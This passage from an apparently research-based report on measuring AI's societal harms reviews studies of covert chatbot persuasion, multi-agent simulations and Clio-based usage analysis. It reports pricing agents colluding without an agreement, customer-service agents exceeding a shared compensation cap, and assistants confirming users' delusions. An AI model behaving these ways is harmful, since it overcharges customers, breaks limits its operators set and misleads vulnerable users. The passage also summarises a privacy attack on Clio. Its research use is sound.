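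Nguyen and colleagues found that texts generally varied more when the AI model supplied ideas and a person wrote the text than when the roles were reversed. Scientific hypotheses that people wrote from AI ideas were even more varied than those written by people working alone. An assistant that drew on five models and many invented personas also preserved more variety in most settings.

Changing the prompt has had mixed results in making outputs more varied. In the experiment by Inoshita and colleagues, specific instructions to strengthen the argument made the essays differ more in the depth of their arguments. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of asking for a more original metaphor, and all five generally raised the variety scores. The most common idea also became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues,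 2026) tested 25 prompts, most of them based on methods such as brainstorming. Some made individual ideas more original, but models from five companies still produced similar ideas.

None of these experiments tests an assistant that learns each user's style from that user's own writing, which is the kind of personalization that preserves variety in the model by Thejaswi and colleagues. Defaults also matter, because a student who pastes in an essay and asks for improvements doesn't benefit from a better prompt that somebody else knows. Developers could build such prompts into their products, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, but would then need to compare outputs across many users to find out whether the prompts worked.

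### Small shifts in the same direction

Small effects on many people can add up in politics too. If an assistant's passing remarks raised support for a policy by one percentage point among 10 million users, the policy would gain 100,000 supporters.

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a chosen political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that long conversations full of information shifted attitudes most, but cautioned that people might not choose such conversations outside a study.

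Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built an assistant with ChatGPT-like features and randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters in three US states to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

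| Persuasion | Shift in attitudes | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, hidden | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One conversation, open | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The hidden campaign failed largely because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, 40% of the people in that group never saw basic income mentioned. Assuming that only the other 60% changed their views, those people moved by just 0.06 standard deviations on average. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users discuss politics.

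The one-point shift is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Among 10 million users, the campaign might therefore lose 160,000 supporters or gain 370,000. The trial also pushed people in opposite directions depending on their existing beliefs, whereas a company with a political aim would push everyone the same way. Opponents of basic income moved more (0.057 standard deviations) than supporters did (0.022), partly because arguments in favor were easier for the assistant to slip in.

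We cannot infer from these results how an assistant would affect an election. Politicians give basic income little attention, and the vote on it in this trial was hypothetical. Before a real election, people might ask their assistants about the candidates, which would give the assistants more chances to influence them. But voters would also hear from campaigns, journalists and friends, and many would already have made up their minds. The large effect of the open conversation was measured immediately afterward, so some of it could fade before anyone voted.

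Survey answers may also be poor predictors of behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI models led more of them to take actions such as signing real petitions. But the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behavior. Researchers therefore can't convert even an accurately measured shift in opinion into a number of votes.

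## Experiments with groups of interacting AI agents

To study multi-agent hazards, researchers have to run the agents together, because what each agent does depends on what the others have just done. Researchers studying homogenization, by contrast, can collect each person's work separately and compare it later.

One of the two booksellers' pricing agents matches its rival's price, and the other charges 2% more than its rival. Tested separately against a rival that always charges $20, they would charge $20 and $20.40, and both would pass. Running against each other, they would push the price to about $145 after 100 rounds of updates and $399,000 after 500.

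Anyone who knew both rules could work this out on a calculator. But nobody has a short rule for how a language model sets prices, so a tester would need to know how it responds to every history its rivals might produce. If two sellers each choose among 100 prices, ten rounds have 10^40 possible histories. Testers can sample only a few of these and don't know which ones the agents will create for each other. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that safe models may form an unsafe group, because one model's output becomes another's input and small deviations can grow. The paper is conceptual, so the evidence has to come from simulations.

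### How a simulation works

Researchers write a prompt for each agent that gives it a role and a goal, such as selling a product at the highest total profit. They also decide what each agent can see, which agents can message one another, and how actions determine payoffs. A program then runs the experiment in rounds. In each round, it shows the agents the latest results, collects their actions and updates the shared situation. Since a language model doesn't retain information between calls, the program also supplies a record of past rounds and often the agent's own notes.

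Researchers define failure separately from the agents' goals, and a script or an outside judge checks the log for it. In a pricing simulation, for example, they might measure the market price, regardless of what the agents say about competing.

An experimenter can run the same situation many times and change one thing, which an observer of deployed agents cannot do. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) recommend varying features such as the order of turns, what agents remember and whose actions they can see. If a group pattern disappears when one feature changes, that feature probably helped cause it.

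*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among interacting agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents want the same result but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals leave one another worse off than necessary, for instance by overloading a server they share. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group, such as customers when sellers jointly keep prices high. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, a classification like this gives researchers failures to look for but can't show which conditions produce each one.

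### Sellers, majorities and handoffs

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 such failures in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In one simulation, three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, every seller posts a price and can send the others a short message. The seller with the lowest price gets the whole sale, and sellers who tie split it. Competing sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to 10. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices trended upward or stayed at 15 or more.

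They ran three versions of the prompt, none of which mentioned coordination, five times each. The agents colluded in one run with the basic prompt, in none when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three when the prompt added a patient, reward-seeking personality. Five runs per prompt are too few to establish that the personality made the difference.

Huang and colleagues call this scenario tacit collusion, which normally means collusion without an agreement. In one run, though, all three sellers charged 15 from the first round, and one wrote that "collaborating on sensible pricing helps us all succeed." A tester could therefore recognize the cartel from a transcript, provided that it included the whole group's messages.

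In the second scenario, ten agents discussed a false news story about a revolutionary battery. A majority of seven had searched popular coverage, while the other three had checked technical sources and found that the scientists had withdrawn their paper. After five rounds, another agent summarized the evidence and gave a verdict. It called the story true in six of ten runs.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the summarizing agent gave in to the majority, but their detailed records mostly don't support this. In four of the six failed runs, more of the agents' judgments were "fake" than "true." In another run, the summarizer correctly called the story fake although most judgments were "true." The popularity and prestige of the news sources may have misled it more than the number of agents on each side.

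A companion experiment provides better evidence of majority influence. A moderator had to choose how to fix an overheating phone. Analysts who had read customer complaints wanted to slow the processor, while engineers had correctly traced the problem to a software bug. With seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator that initially favored the right repair switched to the wrong one in all four runs. With three analysts and seven engineers, a moderator that initially favored the wrong repair switched to the right one in three of four runs.

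In the third scenario, one agent interprets a technical report on a product, a second writes an advertisement from that interpretation, and a third polishes the advertisement. Neither of the last two sees the original report. Huang and colleagues ran this chain three times for each of five products and had GPT-5 score how far the final text had drifted from the report, from 1 (accurate) to 10 (invented claims). The average score was 6.4. Most of the 61 errors they classified were omissions (32) or exaggerations (24), and only two were fabrications.

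One report said that a phone's 10x digital zoom reduced image quality and that its maker advised against using the phone at a beach or pool. The final advertisement promised zoom "without losing quality" and left out the warning about water. The first agent had passed on the limits of the zoom correctly, but the second introduced the false claim, so a tester could have caught it by giving the second agent the same text and checking its advertisement. The chain made the error worse because the last agent couldn't check the claim against the report. The experiment didn't test a single agent writing the advertisement from the full report, so it can't show how much of the drift came from the handoffs.

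### Telling agents to behave well

None of these three scenarios tested how agents respond to an instruction to behave well. Huang and colleagues write that agents may continue to exploit a situation after being warned to avoid collusion or act fairly, but their three pricing prompts contained no such warning. Some of their other scenarios come closer to testing this.

In one experiment, five agents share a server with 20 units of computing capacity, and each requests between 2 and 8. If the requests total more than 20, the server sharply cuts every agent's share. If all five agents request 8, each gets only 2, whereas each would get 4 if they all requested 4. When the prompt prioritized avoiding overload over each agent's own work, the group wasted less capacity but still overloaded the server.

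In another scenario, three agents must divide up the three steps of a project, and the project fails if any step goes unclaimed. When the agents had a vague instruction to consider the interests of the system, three of six runs failed. An explicit warning about unclaimed steps reduced this to one of six. But when one or two of the steps paid very badly, five of six runs failed despite the warning.

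The clearest result came from a medical scenario in which five agents handled a patient's case in turn. The third agent, playing a senior clinician, recommended the wrong treatment. When the later agents' prompts stressed the clinician's experience, the final decision was wrong in all ten runs, even though the prompts also said that authorities can make mistakes. It was wrong in none of ten runs when the prompts did not mention that experience.

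Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested a ban on collusion in simulated markets with two firms. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that stating the ban only in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but enforcing it from outside did. The pattern is similar in the server and project scenarios, where instructions helped but the agents still had a reason to leave the sacrifice to someone else.

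### How two sellers can overcharge without an agreement

Sellers that never exchange a message can also keep prices high. Suppose two firms sell competing products that each cost $1 to make, and there are 1,000 potential customers. If the prices are p and r, the first firm's share of the customers is

share = e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for people who buy nothing. When a firm raises its price, some of its customers switch to its rival and others stop buying. The firms' profits per round are as follows.

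| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $222 | $222 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $337 | $337 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $413 | $198 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither firm can earn more by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.93. At $1.93, the number of people who buy nothing rises from 57 to 274, and those who still buy pay 46 cents more.

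If both firms charge $1.93, either one could gain $76 in a round by cutting its price to $1.66. But if its rival responds by cutting too, and both then charge $1.47, each earns $115 less per round than it did at $1.93, so even one round of retaliation outweighs the gain. Both firms can therefore keep charging $1.93 without agreeing to, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI agents would behave this way. They put two GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds at a time. The agents could see past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the formula for demand, and they could not send messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Neither agent knew that its rival was a computer.

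Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. One included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability," and the other included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A manager could write either prompt without intending to fix prices.

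The agents appeared from their notes to be avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether these notes affected prices by resetting saved runs to an early round, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting it choose again. The agent set a substantially higher price. A judge reading that plan would see ordinary business advice. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, however, so worry about price wars probably explains only part of the result.

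### Markets with several different models

Real competitors may buy pricing software from different companies, so Lee put four sellers in a similar market and varied which models ran them. Each combination was run 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The models were the cheapest from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum.

Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured:

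collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
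| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The figure for GPT-5 nano is negative because its sellers charged so much that they drove customers away, not because they competed hard. The remaining customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

Using different models did not reliably protect buyers. Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some mixtures seemed more collusive than their component models and others less, but none of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

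Lee's results also complicate the retaliation explanation. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut a Claude or Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price only about one time in five. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs they stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. Some high prices in these experiments may therefore come from inertia or poor judgment rather than a profitable strategy. Fish and colleagues partly guarded against this by first selecting a model that could price well as a monopolist.

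### Bias that appears only in the group

Groups of agents can also develop shared habits that nobody designed. Ashery and colleagues (2025) studied groups with no central coordinator. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the agents converged on shared conventions, and the groups developed collective biases even when the agents showed no such bias on their own.

This sounds paradoxical, but a small invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose 1,000 agents need a common name for something, and half start with name A and half with name B. In each round, every agent sees the name that one randomly chosen agent is using. Agents that use B always switch when they see A. Agents that use A switch only 90% of the time when they see B. If x is the share using A, then on average

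next round's share = x + 0.1 × x × (1 − x)

The share of agents using name A rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round and to more than 99% after 50 rounds. But if a tester asked new agents to choose a name, half would choose A and half B, because the bias is in how agents react to one another.

A tester who already suspected this could detect it in a single agent by showing the agent invented encounters and counting how often it switched. Group experiments are useful partly because they show testers which encounters to try. A shared preference for one name is harmless, but the same process could lead a group of purchasing agents to favor one supplier for no good reason.

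### Whether the results carry over to real use

These simulations are much simpler than the situations they represent. In the pricing experiments, no new competitor can enter the market, customers can't bargain, and no regulator is watching. Huang and colleagues also designed some roles to create trouble, such as the clinician with strong biases. Such a test can show that a failure is possible, but its failure rate is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

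Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety tests and found that the realism of the setting systematically affects how safe agents appear. They also ran twelve models on four of the tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models consistently, although none of those four was about interacting agents.

The age of the tested models is a smaller problem than it was. GPT-4 is long outdated, but the August 2026 version of the paper by Fish and colleagues reports that the pricing results still hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning level. Several of Huang and colleagues' scenarios used older models such as GPT-4o mini, so tests of similar failures in newer models are especially useful.

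In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested groups of AI agents in five simulated workplaces. They used ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro but no Claude or Gemini models. In one workplace, several customer service agents could each compensate a customer up to their own limit, but the total was not supposed to exceed $40. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they still went over $40 in 47 of 60 runs. Every model did so at least once, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in two of its six runs. Each payment was within the limit of the agent that made it, so a judge who checked only those limits would have approved them all.

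Another workplace experiment tested how accurately agents passed on a definite fact, whether a manager's proposed discount had been approved. The final email to the customer misstated the discount's status in only 38 of 150 runs, about a quarter, but this still supports Huang and colleagues' finding that meaning can drift along a chain of agents.

Deference to authority also recurred, but more weakly. Reviewers wrongly blamed an outside supplier for an incident in 20% of runs when a vice president with power over them made the claim, compared with 1.7% when an intern did. Huang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but their jump from zero to ten failures in ten runs was a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

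No model was the safest in all five workplaces, so choosing a better model may not be enough. Ma and colleagues had more success changing the workflow. For example, they added an independent check of the evidence before reviewers recorded the cause of an incident. After they repaired all five workplaces, the targeted failures occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs, all in the handoff scenario. These runs used a single model, so the repairs might work less well with other models.

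Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing simulations with data from deployed systems, such as agents' activity on the public network Moltbook. Lee cites some field evidence on older pricing software from German gas stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted the software, but not when only one did. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. Economists may therefore soon be able to make a similar comparison for language models.

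## Usage records from deployed assistants

AI companies already have enormous amounts of field data on chatbots because they log what users ask and how the assistants reply. Users start these conversations without being paid to, and there are enough users for the logs to include events too rare to show up in a trial of 2,000 volunteers. But the logs also contain medical histories, business secrets and confessions that users don't expect a stranger to read.

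### How Clio works

Anthropic's solution is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system in which AI models read the conversations and researchers see only summaries of large groups of them. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out identifying details. Software converts the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones, then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

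Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. This test of topic identification did not cover harder judgments, such as whether a user was distressed or the assistant had behaved badly.

Clio can reveal some hazards that don't appear in any single transcript. In one case, it grouped conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found that the accounts were working together.

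For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections by dropping the minimum group size and letting a few authorized employees trace results to individual accounts. Even then, Clio is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case, because it is designed to find patterns across many conversations. It also can't show what people did after they closed the chat.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

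In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to search a sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could undermine people's own judgment. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They looked for three corresponding kinds of risk.

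| Disempowerment potential | What happens in the conversation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to a false belief | It confirms that a neighbor is spying through the television |
| Value judgment distortion | The user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong | It declares a partner "toxic," and the user accepts the verdict |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | It writes a breakup message, and the user sends it unchanged |

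A small model first screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

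Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe risks, at 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The second estimate includes all conversations with severely vulnerable users, whether or not the assistant harmed them.

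The risks were concentrated in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these risks, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so an overall average understates the risk in personal conversations.

Reality distortion usually came from the assistant agreeing with the user, and seldom from invented facts. In one group of conversations, users treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of surveillance, and the assistant answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN." Most of these exchanges escalated. A red teamer could reproduce this pattern in one long session, so for these failures the records mainly help testers choose which rare conversations to try.

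### Potential and actual harm

Most of these figures count conversations that could have harmed someone. A user may ask whether a partner is toxic, read the answer and ignore it. Sharma and colleagues compare this to visiting a doctor, where the patient depends on the doctor's knowledge but may still get exactly the care they want. A transcript rarely contains enough about a user's values to show whether the assistant led the user away from them.

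Users sometimes reveal what happened. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some people had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of beliefs the assistant endorsed. Signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. These users had typically sent a message the assistant wrote, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me."

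Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds. A user who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot, and one who still holds a false belief doesn't know there is anything to report. But the rates could also be too high, because the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check these classifiers against.

The study's definition of disempowerment leaves out some slow societal effects that session tests also miss. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act according to their values. Junior lawyers who never learn to draft contracts would probably not count as disempowered.

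### Rising rates and satisfied users

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than others. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for several months, which a new model alone would not explain. A shift toward personal topics can't fully explain it either, since rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. If models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would rate a conversation to complain about broken code, and personal conversations would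 make up more of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues do not choose among these explanations.

For all three kinds of harm, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to rated conversations overall. They also approved more often than average of conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They approved less often than average only where the signs of actual harm often included regret. People in the trial of sycophantic chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues likewise tended to prefer the version that agreed with them.

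These ratings matter because companies have long used human feedback to train assistants. Many train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then reward the assistant for answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were about as disempowering as those picked without it, so the model neither strongly encouraged the problem nor reliably prevented it.

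### OpenAI's counts of people in distress

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The technology newsletter Platformer converted them into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

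| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but it gave no new prevalence estimates. If the old shares still held, about 630,000 of those users would show signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would fall into each of the other two groups.

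These figures show how many people depend on ChatGPT responding well, but they do not measure harm from it. Any population of this size includes people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and many of them would be ill even if they had never used a chatbot. OpenAI estimated that a recent update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65% to 80%.

We also can't tell from a weekly count how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people express suicidal intent each week, the annual total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each time. The low end would suggest lasting illness, and the high end many brief crises.

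### Rare cases and false alarms

All these rates depend on classifiers, AI models that label conversations, and even an accurate classifier can produce a badly wrong rate for a rare event. If 500 in every million conversations are severe, a classifier that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others will flag about 1,450 conversations, nearly three times the true number.

| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
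|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 998,500 | 998,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 99.9% of the conversations correctly, yet 69% of its flags are false alarms. A company that simply counted flags would report a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true 0.05%. OpenAI gives a medical example of the same problem. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

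Researchers can correct for this if they know the classifier's error rates:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

However, the correction is very sensitive to small errors. If the researchers believed that the false alarm rate was 0.12% instead of 0.1%, they would estimate a true rate of 0.028%, little more than half the correct figure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. Someone would have to read those conversations to confirm that they were harmless, which Clio is designed to avoid.

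Sharma and colleagues checked their main ratings against a person's judgment on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement on a difficult task, but 50 conversations are far too few to establish the false alarm rate for severe cases. The reported severe rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 1,100 of them.

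The true error could be much smaller, and other errors push the estimate down. In a separate check, for example, the screening step discarded about 12% of the conversations that the main classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise. The figure of 76,000 conversations a day is therefore best read as a rough indication of scale.

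Comparisons between topics or over time are more reliable than absolute rates. A constant false alarm rate would add the same amount to every topic, so it could not make relationship conversations look eight times as risky as software ones. It also could not create a rising trend. Comparisons can still mislead if the error rate varies, for example because the model misreads emotional language more often than code.

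Better classifiers will help only up to a point, because people disagree about which responses are desirable. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge responses in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

### Following the same person

Despite its size, the study by Sharma and colleagues has the same central weakness as session testing. They write that "privacy restrictions limit us to analyzing single chat transcripts," so they could not have detected a gradual change like the widower's.

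OpenAI analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence and the use of pet names in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The company had never studied users' emotional attachment before, according to the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI and researchers at MIT also ran the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues as part of the same project.

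Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Software labeled each conversation and linked the labels, but not the text, to an internal user number. Most users rarely triggered most of the labels, but for a small number in the top tenth, more than half of their conversations triggered them.

Phang and colleagues measured change in people with at least 14 days of use by fitting a line to the daily share of each person's conversations that triggered each label. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. People entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users, so some of the falling lines may reflect a return to normal after an unusual period. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events such as a breakup caused the increases.

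The researchers also received 4,076 answers to a short survey, some of them from people whose conversations they had labeled. Among these people, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional signs, which is some evidence that the labels measured something real. But people chose whether to answer, and the comparison could include only around 400 of them.

ChatGPT now uses some information from earlier conversations for safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless without the context of an earlier conversation. A specialized model writes short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm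 cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. The notes cover only acute danger, so they would not help a man who is slowly losing touch with his friends.

Researchers could learn more by asking people for permission to link all their conversations. They could then see whether loneliness came before or after heavy use, and regular surveys could record what the transcripts leave out, such as how often the widower calls his friends. Anthropic already tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude use and compare their answers over time. Users can also download their conversations and donate them to a university. Unlike any single company's logs, donated histories could cover several companies' assistants.

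However, volunteers may be unrepresentative, and the people with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to share them. Serious cases would also be rare. If donors resembled ChatGPT's users in general, 10,000 of them would include only about 15 with heightened emotional attachment in a given week. Even with linked histories, researchers could not establish cause without a comparison group or random assignment.

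Studying these records poses a considerable risk to privacy. Months of conversations can identify someone even after software removes every name, because few people share the same combination of job, illness and divorce. The conversations also describe relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that Clio's insights never concern a specific individual's behavior. The company has said it would need to reconsider its privacy safeguards before supporting research that follows people over time.

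Even group summaries can leak information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations to a collection that included invented medical chats. They recovered a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system, because an outsider would not know when a study was taking place and Clio samples only a small part of its traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could know when a study was taking place.

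### Who controls the records

Outsiders usually learn only what a company decides to measure and publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to keep usage data private, even when releasing it would serve the public. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing Sharma and colleagues' unflattering results, and OpenAI for publishing its estimates of suicidal intent. But nobody outside either company can repeat these analyses on the same conversations.

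*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial remedy that Anthropic tried that year. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They used Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested.

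The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could object only on grounds of privacy, safety, confidentiality or accuracy. But Anthropic chose the partners, ran the analyses on its own servers and reviewed every group description before releasing it. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the descriptions in each study, mostly to avoid spreading ways around its safeguards.

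The partners could not check labels against the underlying conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), is that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, and may label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy." Anthropic therefore advises against using group descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. Sharma and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their main rates by letting the classifier answer "none."

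If companies let independent auditors read a random sample of conversations from users who had consented, the auditors could measure the false alarm rate themselves. They could also keep one classifier fixed from year to year. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and methods will change, so an apparent improvement could come from a safer assistant or a narrower definition. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, which other companies could apply to their own records.

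## Hiring records across many employers

A company's chat logs show only that company's dealings with a user. Combined hiring records from several companies can show what each decided about the same person. No single employer has all of these records, but a vendor that screens applicants for many employers may.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed hiring records from pymetrics, a company that sold screening software. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They provide the clearest field measurement so far of a harm that nobody could see in a single decision.

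The pymetrics models were classifiers, not chatbots or language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

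On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because each position attracted about 2,400 applications, more than recruiters could have read. They don't know what each employer did with the recommendations.

### The four-fifths rule

Under US guidelines from 1978, a hiring procedure has an adverse impact on a group if two things are true. It selects the group's members at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, and the difference is statistically significant. Among applicants who gave their race, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people, the most-selected group:

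impact ratio = 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90

This is above 0.8, so the models pass. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

However, a pooled ratio can hide large differences between jobs. In this invented example, 400 Black and 400 White people apply for each of two jobs.

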